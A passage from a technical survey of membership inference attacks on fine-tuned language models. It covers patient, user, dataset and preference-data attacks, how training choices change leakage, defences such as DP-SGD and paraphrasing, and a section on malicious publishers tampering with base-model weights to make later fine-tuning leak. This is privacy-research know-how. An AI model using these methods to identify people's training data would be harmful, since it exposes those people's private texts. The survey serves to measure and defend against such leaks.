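| 100 | 0.92 | 37% | 0.67 | 4.3% |

Averaging also makes any other consistent difference between the groups easier to detect. If the comparison letters come from another town and score 0.05 lower for that reason alone, a test on 100 letters detects that difference as readily as an equal difference caused by membership.

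### All of one patient's notes

In their attack on ClinicalBERT, Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested membership by patient, using 99 patients from the training set and 89 held out. In the main text, they say only that they aggregated each patient's passages to get a combined score. The reference score's AUC rose from 0.900 for single passages to 0.992 for patients, and the loss attack's rose from 0.662 to 0.915. With a threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 10%, the reference score found all 99 member patients and the loss attack found 49. The published precision figures imply that each attack wrongly flagged seven of the 89 held-out patients.

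The test used about 40 passages per patient. If the scores are normally distributed, three or four independent passages would be enough to produce the rise from 0.900 to 0.992, so the passages from one patient seem to provide heavily overlapping evidence of membership.

The same experiments show that a mismatched comparison group can inflate an attack's measured success. When the non-members came from i2b2, a different collection of medical notes, the loss attack had an AUC of 0.812 on single passages and 1.000 on patients. It was far from perfect on patients when members and non-members came from the same collection, so much of its success with i2b2 must have come from differences between the two collections.

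### Fresh texts by the same person

The patient test used the training notes themselves. An attacker may instead have other texts by the same person, such as emails the person sent to the attacker. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, called user inference, that uses such texts to test whether a model was fine-tuned on anything the person wrote. The attack can work because a model trained on some of a person's texts often predicts the person's other texts better too.

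The statistic is the average reference score of the m fresh texts:

T = (1/m) × Σ [log p_T(xᵢ) − log p_R(xᵢ)]

The reference is the pretrained model. Kandpal and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which the target has learned the fine-tuning distribution exactly and the reference has learned the same distribution without this person. The expected value of T then lies between two bounds:

log α + KL(person ‖ others) < T ≤ α × χ²(person ‖ others)

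Here α is the person's share of the fine-tuning data. KL and χ² measure how much the person's texts differ from everybody else's, and both are zero if they don't differ. People are therefore most exposed if they contributed a large share of the data or write distinctively. The lower bound is informative only when KL is greater than −log α, which is 4.6 for someone who wrote 1% of the texts.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million weights, on texts from half the users in each of four datasets. They set aside a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker.

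| Dataset | A "user" is | Users | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | a sender | 136 | 0.88 | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| CC-News | a website | 2,839 | 0.66 | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | a first author | 16,511 | 0.57 | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Reddit comments | an account | 5,194 | 0.56 | 1.5% | 7.1% |

The Enron senders were the easiest to detect. There are few of them, so each one supplied a large share of the data, and emails contain names, addresses and signatures. Quoted replies may also have helped, since a held-out email given to the attacker can repeat passages from one in the fine-tuning set. But the TPR of 4.4% is only three of 68 people, at a threshold that allows no false alarms.

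More texts helped the attacker, but far less than the square-root rule predicts for independent texts. On CC-News, the AUC was 0.620 with one article per website and 0.681 with 50. Fifty independent articles would have raised it to about 0.98, and the actual gain is what the rule predicts for between two and three independent articles. Averaging the scores was the best way to combine texts. On Enron, it gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for using only the highest score and 0.58 for using only the lowest. A single Enron email gave an AUC of 0.73.

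To study the most exposed users, Kandpal and colleagues created artificial users by inserting the same phrase into every text by a real user. A ten-token phrase raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65 on Reddit, and a five-token phrase raised it from 0.63 to 0.69 on CC-News. A fixed email signature could have the same effect. The amount of data per user mattered even more. For artificial CC-News users, the AUC was 0.77 when each had 100 articles in the fine-tuning set and close to chance when each had five.

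A larger model did not leak more about users. The AUC on CC-News was 0.653 for a GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights and 0.658 for the smaller one. Using GPT-2 as the reference instead of the true base model lowered the AUC on Enron from 0.88 to 0.74 but hardly changed it on CC-News.

### A whole dataset

Authors and publishers usually want to know about a body of work. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed a test for this purpose, to be run by an independent arbiter:

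1. The author supplies the suspect texts and some private texts of the same kind that the developer cannot have seen, such as rejected drafts.
2. The arbiter calculates 52 membership scores for every text.
3. On half of the texts, the arbiter fits a linear regression that uses these scores to tell suspect texts from private ones.
4. On the other half, the arbiter compares the average output for the two groups with a t-test, which gives the probability (the p-value) of so large a difference if the groups were really alike.
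5. The arbiter repeats this with ten random splits and combines the p-values.

Some of the 52 scores compare the suspect model with a reference model. Maini and colleagues tested pretrained models, which have no earlier version, so they chose references that had not trained on general web text: one trained on freely licensed text and three trained on synthetic text. If the suspect model is fine-tuned, the arbiter could use its base model as the reference. The private texts also partly replace an oracle reference, because they share the suspect texts' gain from domain adaptation.

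With 1,000 texts, the test detected the training data of a 12-billion-weight Pythia model in all 20 sections of the Pile, at p-values below 0.1. It produced no false positives when both groups were non-members. The test combines p-values in a way that makes false positives rare, since ten p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.65.

In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) turned this test into a score to measure its AUC. They used scores such as perplexity, without a reference model. After they trained Pythia-2.8B further on Wikipedia articles with LoRA, the AUC was 0.590 for one article and 0.997 for a collection of 500. For Phi-2, fine-tuned to answer questions, the AUC was 0.793 for one question and 0.993 for a set of 20.

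By the bell-curve calculation, the 500 articles were worth about 150 independent ones and the 20 questions about nine, much larger fractions than for one patient's notes or one website's news. Articles drawn at random from a large source have less in common than texts by one author, so averaging removes more of the noise. Averaging helps little if the single-text scores are close to chance, and Puerto and colleagues put the minimum useful AUC for a paragraph at about 0.51.

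Dataset inference has a weakness: it requires the suspect and private texts to come from the same distribution, because the regression in step 3 learns any difference between the two groups, whatever caused it. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 posts by one blogger and ran the test on other posts by the same blogger. They had shuffled all the posts before splitting them, yet the test wrongly identified the unseen posts as training data in all five runs, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A classifier using only the words could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59). Each post has its own topic, and the test used 5 to 25 passages from each, so the passages probably provided far less independent evidence than the t-test assumed.

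They address this by generating the comparison texts. They fine-tune a language model on some of the author's passages, have it write new endings for others, and compare the real endings with the generated ones. Since generated text also differs from human text, they train two classifiers to tell the endings apart, one on the words alone and one on the words plus the suspect model's membership scores. They conclude that the suspect model was trained on the author's text only if the second classifier does significantly better.

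On the blog, this test gave a p-value of 0.01 for the training posts and 0.13 for the unseen ones. It also classified 16 sections of the Pile correctly at a cut-off of 0.05. But four of the 16 non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the cut-off of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have produced four false positives.

Two other methods from 2025 don't need the model's probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports success as long as the developer trained on at least half of the suspect texts. In *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the dataset and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. The outputs change more if the dataset was in the original training data. This method requires permission to fine-tune the model.

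### Preference data

Developers often train a fine-tuned model further on human preferences. Each record contains a prompt, a response that people preferred (the chosen response) and one they liked less (the rejected response). In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the developer trains the language model directly on these records. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences, then trains the language model to produce responses that get high rewards from it.

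*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) introduced PREMIA, an attack that compares the aligned model with its predecessor. To test a single response, the attacker divides its probability under the aligned model by its probability under the predecessor. A high ratio suggests membership for a chosen response, and a low ratio suggests it for a rejected response. To test a whole record, the attacker subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the chosen response's ratio.

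DPO makes this comparison a natural one. Let S_c and S_r be the reference scores of the chosen and rejected responses, with the predecessor as the reference. The DPO loss on a record is

−log σ(β × (S_c − S_r))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Training on a record lowers this loss by raising S_c − S_r, which is close to what the attacker measures.

PREMIA subtracts the ratios themselves, not their logarithms, so records with large ratios dominate. If one record has log-ratios of 3 and 1 and another has 8 and 6, both pairs differ by 2, but PREMIA scores the first record about 17 and the second about 2,580. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the score to use mean log-probabilities per response token.

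Feng and colleagues tested the attack on Stack Exchange answers, where the chosen answer had more votes, and on film reviews from IMDB, where the chosen text was more positive. The AUCs in the table use the model from just before preference training as the reference.

| Data, model | DPO, chosen response | DPO, rejected response | DPO, whole record | PPO, whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, GPT-2 | 0.824 | 0.749 | 0.899 | 0.515 |
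| Stack Exchange, Mistral-7B | 0.803 | 0.760 | 0.932 | 0.522 |
| IMDB, GPT-2 | 0.636 | 0.713 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| IMDB, Mistral-7B | 0.572 | 0.611 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

DPO leaks much more than PPO, presumably because PPO exposes the language model to the records only through the reward model's scores. These experiments did not attack the reward model, which trains on the records directly. On Stack Exchange, combining the two responses gave a higher AUC than either alone.

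The IMDB results are weaker because the task is easy. Mistral-7B distinguished chosen from rejected reviews over 90% of the time after a fifth of an epoch. It had learned to prefer positive reviews in general, which raises S_c − S_r for unseen records too, much as domain adaptation raises the scores of non-member texts.

Some of the Stack Exchange signal may not come from preference training. The Mistral model had an AUC of 0.61 on rejected responses before that training, although its AUC for whole records was only 0.55. Feng and colleagues did not report the TPR at a low FPR, so it is unclear how many records an attacker could identify with confidence.

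By 2026, researchers were using this kind of attack to test private training methods. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that adding noise during fine-tuning did not sufficiently protect DPO models against it. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies a narrower attack, in which the attacker already has the prompt and both responses and wants to know which response the annotator preferred. Because one can often guess the better response from the text alone, the attacker compares the aligned model's preference with a prior model's, which never saw the labels.

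In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on its own attempts at questions with checkable answers, so there is no fixed text to score. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) still reports AUCs between 0.71 and 0.83 on mathematics models trained with two such methods, GRPO and DAPO. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR was between 7% and 15%.

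## How the fine-tuning recipe and defences change the leak

Every attack described so far works only if fine-tuning raises a member's likelihood more than that of similar texts outside the training set. The model's owner largely determines the size of this difference by choosing how long to train, how many texts to train on, and which weights to update. Some of these choices can also serve as defences.

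### What a text adds to its own score

A rough calculation for plain gradient descent shows how the choices matter. A text's gradient, g, lists how fast its loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves every weight a small step the other way. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, B the number of texts in each step, and E the number of passes over the set. Each time a text comes up, it lowers its own loss by about η‖g‖²/B, so after E passes

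own effect ≈ η × E × ‖g‖² / B

The other texts change its loss too. Text i lowers it by about η × (g · gᵢ) / B per pass. The product g · gᵢ is positive when a step that helps text i also helps this one, as it usually does for texts of the same kind. Over the whole set,

shared effect ≈ η × E × (sum of g · gᵢ over the other texts) / B

A non-member gains only from the shared effect, which is the domain-adaptation gain, while a member also gains from its own effect, the result of training on that text itself. The own effect grows with the learning rate and the number of passes, and a text that appears k times in the set has k times the effect. In the letting agency's set, the stock line "Please let us know if you have any questions" has a small gradient because the base model already predicts it, so training on it adds almost nothing. The complaint about the harpsichord has a large gradient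 that few other letters share, so much of its gain comes from its own presence in the set.

The calculation is only a guide, because gradients shrink as the loss falls and most people fine-tune with optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale the steps.

Ilić and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, after fine-tuning it on XSum. They counted only tokens the model predicted wrongly and sorted the texts into five groups by difficulty. Members' log-probabilities rose by an average of 0.312 per token in the easiest group and 0.279 in the hardest, while non-members' rose by 0.041 and 0.005. Almost all of the members' gain on these tokens was therefore the own effect. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the own effect made up only 16% of the average member's gain, but that experiment counted every token and used a different model and data.

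### Passes, learning rate and repeated texts

One pass over the data is enough to cause a large leak. Ilić and colleagues used EZ-MIA, which scores only the target's wrong predictions, to attack GPT-2-XL after each pass. The AUC was 0.895 after one pass and 0.957 after three, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 54.1% to 90.2%. The gap between the loss on training texts and held-out texts also widened.

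Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *SOFT*, fine-tuned Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and found the same pattern, with significant leakage after a single pass and more leakage from larger models. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, also found that larger models leaked more. After five passes of full fine-tuning on WikiText, the plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.601 against the smallest GPT-2, 0.990 against GPT-2-XL and 0.9999 against Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, so an attacker would hardly need a reference model against the two larger models.

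There is little evidence on how the learning rate alone affects the leak. Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 at three rates, the highest 50 times the lowest, but pooled the results to compare fine-tuning methods. When Ilić and colleagues halved the rate for GPT-2 in their later LT-MIA experiments, EZ-MIA identified about as many members of AG News and XSum as before. A halved rate may need more passes over the data to reach the same loss, so a model owner can't rely on a lower rate to reduce the leak.

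Most experiments on repeated texts measure whether the model reproduces a text, not how high the text scores. Savine replaced 16 of about 3,000 medical texts with copies of one sentence about a drug interaction, then prompted the fine-tuned model with the first half of that sentence. At a low temperature, which makes the model pick its most likely tokens, it reproduced all 26 tokens of the second half. At two higher temperatures, it matched at most six tokens in a row. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) also extracted more fine-tuning texts when the texts occurred several times, and repetition helped more than a longer prompt. Removing duplicates before fine-tuning takes little compute and should lower the scores of the repeated texts.

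### Why a larger set leaks less

Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 model on increasing numbers of Wikipedia passages, keeping everything else fixed. The table gives the AUC of three attacks.

| Texts in the set | Loss attack | Plain reference score | EZ-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.583 | 0.684 | 0.870 |
| 50,000 | 0.562 | 0.629 | 0.797 |
| 250,000 | 0.542 | 0.595 | 0.724 |

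The size of the set doesn't enter the rough calculation of the own effect, but it matters indirectly. A larger set contains more texts that resemble any given member, so the model learns much of that member's content from others, and the member's gradient is smaller by the time the model trains on it. More updates also follow each text within a pass, and they can partly undo what the model learned from it. The leak shrinks slowly as the set grows. With 25 times as many texts, EZ-MIA still did better than the plain reference score had on the smallest set.

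Web-scale pretraining takes both trends to an extreme. According to Savine, Meta pretrained Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 tokens per weight for the version with 7 billion weights. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 passages totalling 1.28 million tokens, or about 5,500 weights per token. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of attacks on pretrained models to the fact that developers typically use each piece of pretraining data only once. Fine-tuning also comes last, so no later training overwrites it, and the attacker can use the base model as a reference.

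### The GPT-2 study of 2022

Owners usually decide when to stop training by watching the validation perplexity, which is measured on held-out texts. Mireshghallah and colleagues showed that the leak can grow while this perplexity stays flat. They ran the reference-score attack on GPT-2 after each of 20 passes over the data and divided training into three phases. At first, the validation perplexity falls and the attack finds more members. Then the perplexity levels off while the attack keeps finding more. Finally, the model overfits and the perplexity rises.

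In the middle phase, the gap between training and validation loss was also stable, so an owner monitoring either number would have had no warning of the leak. Tänzer and colleagues had seen the same plateau in BERT classifiers and concluded that exactly where training stopped within it mattered little. That is reasonable if only accuracy matters, but each extra pass during the plateau increases the leak without improving the model.

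The study also compared ways of fine-tuning. In head-only tuning, the owner trains just the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. In adapter tuning, the owner inserts small modules between the model's frozen layers and trains only those modules. The table gives results on Wikipedia text, at stages of training where the validation perplexities were as similar as possible. The attack's FPR was at most 10%, so random guessing would find about 10% of members.

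| Weights trained | Number (millions) | Validation perplexity | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 38.6 | 23.93 | 81.6% |
| All | 124.4 | 23.05 | 19.2% |
| One of the 12 blocks (four tested) | 7.1 | 23.35 to 24.39 | 20.8% to 22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 23.62 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 21.75 | 15.2% |

Head-only tuning is the outlier, leaking four times as much as full fine-tuning at a slightly worse perplexity. Mireshghallah and colleagues think the cause is the location of the trained weights. When everything before the last layer is frozen, the model can't learn better features of the new texts, and may lower the loss mainly by associating particular words with particular contexts. The number of weights doesn't explain the leak, since full fine-tuning trains three times as many, and training half of the model's blocks, about 42 million weights, gave a better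 trade-off between perplexity and leakage.

They checked this with a planted secret. They put 50 copies of a sentence containing a six-digit number in the training data and calculated the secret's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The secret's rank is its position when the model orders all million six-digit numbers by probability. An exposure of about 20 means the true number ranks first and an attacker can extract it. A number the model has not learned at all has an average exposure of about 1.4. On the Enron emails, the exposure was 1.4 after full fine-tuning and 10.8 after head-only tuning, which corresponds to a rank of about 570.

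Exposure and the membership test do not always agree. The larger adapters had an exposure of 14.5 on Enron, higher than the head's, although they leaked little in the membership test on Wikipedia. The smaller adapters had an exposure of 0.8. An owner who chooses a method based on one attack could therefore misjudge how much it leaks under another.

### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

LoRA has since become the most common way to train only part of a model. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns an update B × A, the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank, r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update has 16.8 million trainable numbers, while a rank-16 update has 131,072.

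Ilić and colleagues attacked three models fine-tuned both ways on 10,000 XSum passages, using EZ-MIA.

| Model | Full: AUC | Full: TPR at 1% FPR | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 98.1% of Llama-2's members after full fine-tuning and 4.3% after LoRA. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than model size, and describe the difference for GPT-2 as a 55-fold reduction.

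That comparison doesn't establish that LoRA leaks less at the same quality. Ilić and colleagues trained both versions of each model for three passes at the same learning rate and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, but they published no perplexities for them. People often train LoRA at a higher rate than full fine-tuning because it changes so few weights. A GPT-2 that had learned almost nothing from XSum would also have an AUC near 0.55. Hou and colleagues used one learning rate for every method too, and after five passes on WikiText, the loss attack had an AUC of about 0.49 against every LoRA-tuned model except the 7-billion-weight Llama-2. The models with an AUC near 0.49 may not have learned much either.

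Rashid and colleagues gave LoRA ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and reported validation perplexities. They trained Llama-2 for up to five passes, with early stopping, on news abstracts and on a mixture of Wikipedia text and 1,000 records containing personal details. Their attack used the plain reference score, and each test used 500 members and 500 non-members.

| Data | Method | Validation perplexity | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
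|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Full | 16.00 | 0.810 | 1.6% |
| News | LoRA | 17.04 | 0.746 | 0.0% |
| Wikipedia and personal details | Full | 9.15 | 0.848 | 19.2% |
| Wikipedia and personal details | LoRA | 9.14 | 0.692 | 7.4% |

On the mixed data, the two versions predict new text equally well and LoRA still leaks less, so at least part of its advantage is real. LoRA lowers the TPR by a factor of 2.6, much less than the factor of 55. The attack and the data were different, so the two factors aren't directly comparable, but the mixed data gives the fairer test of the method. However, Zhang and colleagues report that LoRA's better privacy came with a significant loss of quality in their Pythia experiments.

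The LoRA rank affects the leak less than one might expect. Savine fine-tuned Llama-2 for three passes over his descriptions of adverse drug events, varying the rank and which matrices LoRA adapted. Attention layers use four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The table gives the AUC of the reference score.

| Matrices adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
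| Key | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Value | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Output | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Query and key | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Quadrupling the rank added 0.03 or 0.04 to the AUC, while adapting the value matrix instead of the query matrix added at least 0.11. With all four matrices adapted, the AUC rose with the rank up to a rank of about 50 and then levelled off.

Savine considered whether the leak levels off because the trained weights outnumber the data. He rejected this because LoRA trains about 52 million weights at rank 50, while the training texts amount to 558 million numbers once every token becomes a vector. That count overstates the data, because the vectors come from a fixed table and the texts contain only about 110,000 tokens. Even rank 1 on a single matrix trains more weights than that (262,144). He preferred the explanation that useful updates to these matrices have a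 low rank anyway, but his experiment could not test this.

He did not measure quality on held-out text either. He points out that in the original LoRA experiments on GPT-3, adapting the value or output matrix also gave better results on a database-query task (73.0% and 73.2%, against about 70% for query or key). Adapting the matrices that leak most may also teach the model more.

### Training only a prompt

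Prompt-based tuning leaves all of the model's weights unchanged. The owner instead trains a few artificial tokens placed before every input, or similar vectors inside the attention layers. Hou and colleagues compared three versions of this with head-only tuning and LoRA on Llama-2 after five passes over the training data. WebNLG pairs structured facts with sentences that express them. Each cell gives the AUC of the reference score, with the validation perplexity in parentheses.

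| Method | WikiText | XSum | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 0.875 (9.03) | 0.724 (4.45) | 0.678 (1.54) |
| LoRA | 0.793 (8.27) | 0.645 (4.51) | 0.672 (1.52) |
| Prefix tuning | 0.496 (11.04) | 0.494 (6.34) | 0.601 (1.98) |
| Prompt tuning | 0.488 (7.96) | 0.494 (4.24) | 0.576 (1.72) |
| P-tuning | 0.498 (7.59) | 0.503 (4.16) | 0.590 (1.64) |

On WikiText and XSum, prompt tuning and P-tuning had the best perplexities and no measurable leak. Their leak stayed flat over 15 training passes, while the leak from head-only tuning and LoRA grew steadily. Prompt tuning has little room to store texts because its eight trained tokens hold only about 33,000 numbers, compared with 8.4 million for LoRA at rank 16 on two matrices per layer.

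The figures for WikiText and XSum may mean that Llama-2 already predicted these texts well and the prompts changed it little. The comparison omits the perplexity of the model before tuning, so it can't rule this out. Hou and colleagues write that prompts fail to learn new attention patterns on a task like WikiText. On WebNLG, where the model had to learn a new format, LoRA reached a better perplexity than any prompt-based method, and the prompts also leaked a little.

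### Stopping early

Stopping early directly lowers members' scores, because fewer passes mean a smaller own effect. Stopping when the validation perplexity first levels off does not reduce the model's quality, because further passes would not have improved it.

The usual rule of keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss does not prevent the leak. Ilić and colleagues followed it in their main experiments, and at an FPR of 1%, EZ-MIA still identified between 39.4% and 82.6% of the members of fully fine-tuned GPT-2, depending on the dataset. Stopping GPT-2-XL after one pass instead of three would have lowered the TPR from 90.2% to 54.1%. The remaining leak comes from the early passes that also teach the model its new domain, so stopping sooner would lose some of that learning.

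### Adding noise to the gradients

DP-SGD limits the own effect of every text by design. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of each text separately.
2. It shrinks any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C until the length equals C.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of texts.

Clipping most affects unusual texts, because their gradients are large, and the noise hides much of what one text still contributes. The effect shared by many texts of the same kind survives better, because they push the weights in the same direction and their combined contribution is large relative to the noise.

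The guarantee takes the form of two numbers, ε and δ. Take two training sets that are identical except that one contains the text x. For any collection of possible trained models, the probability that training ends in that collection may differ between the two sets by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny δ. Now let the collection be all the models for which an attack answers "member" for x. Training with x then lands in it with a probability equal to the attack's TPR on that text, and training without x with a probability equal to its FPR. So for every possible attack,

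TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148, so the inequality allows any TPR at an FPR of 1%. It guarantees a TPR below 10% at that FPR only if ε is below about 2.3.

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on AG News with DP-SGD and ran their neighbour attack, which compares a text with slightly altered copies. The table compares the measured TPR with the maximum the privacy guarantee allows, ignoring δ.

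| ε | TPR at 1% FPR | Guaranteed limit | TPR at 0.01% FPR | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.29% | none | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1.52% | none | 0.01% | none |
| No DP-SGD | 8.29% | none | 0.29% | none |

The attack did little better than guessing even at ε = 10, where the mathematical guarantee is almost useless. The guarantee covers the worst-case text and the strongest possible attack, whereas the experiment measured average texts and one attack that uses no reference model. An owner who relies on such a large ε is therefore trusting experimental results that a stronger attack could overturn.

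Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, fine-tuned two small models on synthetic clinical notes with and without DP-SGD. They then attacked them with HT-MIA, which compares the target with a reference model on the tokens the target predicts worst. With DP-SGD, the attack's AUC fell from 0.731 to 0.496 on Qwen-3 (0.6 billion weights) and from 0.568 to 0.501 on GPT-2, where it was already close to chance. The AUCs of the loss attack and the loss-ratio attack also fell. They give no ε for these runs, so the strength of the privacy guarantee is unknown.

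They did measure the cost, as accuracy on four medical question sets after three worked examples in the prompt.

| Question set | Qwen-3, ordinary | Qwen-3, DP-SGD | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 28.9% | 28.9% | 29.2% | 26.5% |
| Clinical knowledge | 26.8% | 21.5% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| College biology | 25.7% | 25.7% | 29.3% | 23.6% |
| PubMedQA | 55.8% | 46.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |

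The questions in the top three rows have four possible answers, so guessing gives 25% accuracy, and even the models trained without DP-SGD scored close to that. Only the PubMedQA row, where questions have three possible answers, is informative. There, DP-SGD lowered Qwen-3's accuracy by about ten points and reduced GPT-2's to the level of guessing.

Perplexity shows more clearly how much DP-SGD harms the model. Rashid and colleagues found a validation perplexity of 67.5 without DP-SGD, 96.8 at ε = 50 and 101.1 at ε = 10. The loss attack's AUC was 0.682, 0.516 and 0.506 respectively. Most of the rise in perplexity and most of the fall in AUC had already happened at ε = 50.

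### Rewriting the riskiest texts

Zhang and colleagues designed their defence, SOFT, to avoid the drawbacks of adding noise by changing the data instead of the training algorithm. The owner briefly fine-tunes the model on the original texts, uses the losses to find the texts most exposed to attack, and replaces those with paraphrases before the real fine-tuning. A setting controls how many texts the owner replaces, which determines the balance between privacy and quality. In tests on six kinds of text, SOFT made the attacks less successful, and its models stayed competitive with ordinarily fine-tuned ones.

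Paraphrasing a training text removes its original wording from the fine-tuning set. The score therefore loses the effect of training on that exact wording, but the model keeps the effect of training on a text about the same subject. When Chen and colleagues tested their window-voting attack, WBC, against SOFT, its AUC fell from 0.837 to about 0.494, and the loss ratio's AUC fell from 0.703 to about the same level.

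An AUC at chance means that either the owner replaced almost all the exposed texts or the ones left unchanged leaked very little. If half of the members had kept their original wording and leaked as much as before, WBC's AUC would still have been about 0.67.

The tests measure whether an attacker can recognise the original wording. A paraphrase of the harpsichord complaint still contains the fact that a tenant's boiler leaked onto a harpsichord, and an attacker who scored several rewordings of the letter might detect it. A single run also gives an unstable list of exposed records, as Jebreel and colleagues found for image classifiers, so an owner who rewrites only a few texts may leave others exposed.

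### A base model that someone has tampered with

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, often one that a stranger has uploaded to a public website. Rashid and colleagues showed that a malicious publisher can alter a base model so that it leaks more after someone else fine-tunes it. The publisher needs the candidate texts in advance and must later be able to query the fine-tuned model for its loss. The alteration makes the model overfit the candidates that turn out to be in the fine-tuning set, so their loss falls more than that of the other candidates.

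The table compares the reference score's results for clean and tampered base models after fine-tuning.

| Model and data | AUC, clean | AUC, tampered | TPR at 1% FPR, clean | TPR at 1% FPR, tampered | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, full, news | 0.810 | 0.885 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 16.00 | 16.27 |
| Llama-2, full, Wikipedia and personal details | 0.848 | 0.956 | 19.2% | 56.6% | 9.15 | 11.02 |
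| GPT-Neo, full, Wikipedia and personal details | 0.906 | 0.949 | 24.2% | 51.2% | 19.68 | 19.75 |
| Llama-2, LoRA, Wikipedia and personal details | 0.692 | 0.767 | 7.4% | 7.8% | 9.14 | 9.17 |

The leak grew most on the data with personal details, where the attack found two to three times as many members of fully fine-tuned models. With LoRA, the TPR barely changed, though the AUC still rose. Rashid and colleagues call the change in perplexity negligible, which is true of three of the rows, but perplexity rose by a fifth in the Llama-2 row with the highest TPR. A model's owner could notice this rise only by fine-tuning a clean copy for comparison.

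DP-SGD reduced the effect of the tampering but did not eliminate it. At ε = 10, the reference score against a tampered model had an AUC of 0.612, down from 0.862 without the noise. Its TPR at an FPR of 1% was 1.4%, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

Wen and colleagues (2024) attacked the base model differently, by training it on the candidate texts before it was fine-tuned. When Rashid and colleagues reran that method on Llama-2 and the news data, it lowered the loss on members and non-members alike, and its AUC of 0.766 was no better than an attack on a clean model. Feng and Tramèr (2024) planted traps in the weights that capture fine-tuning texts, but their attacker needs the fine-tuned weights, not just the model's outputs. None of these attacks affects an owner who downloads the base model from its original developer and checks that the files match the published ones.

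## Thresholds, test sets and what a positive result shows

The owner's training recipe determines how much higher members score than other texts. To decide whether a particular text is a member, the attacker also needs a threshold, whose error rate depends on the non-members used to set it.

### From a score to a decision

The attacker collects texts of the same kind that the owner cannot have used, scores them and sorts the scores. With 1,000 such texts and a tolerated FPR of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the attacker calls any suspect text above it a member. Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the same rule for ClinicalBERT, setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores of texts from the general population.

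If the suspect text is a non-member of the same kind as the 1,000 comparison texts, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It beats the tenth-highest comparison score only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,001, or about 1%. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, but the 1% rate applies only if the suspect text could just as well have been one of the comparison texts.

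Even then, the FPR is 1% only on average over the collections of comparison texts the attacker might have gathered. Any one collection gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. The table shows how far the actual FPR can differ from 1%, assuming the texts are independent.

| Non-members | Intended FPR | Non-members that set the threshold | Actual FPR, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
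| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | 0.3% to 2.0% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |

A study with 10,000 non-members can estimate the TPR well at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, the threshold depends on only ten of those texts, so a few odd passages among them can change the TPR a lot.

### How many flagged texts are members

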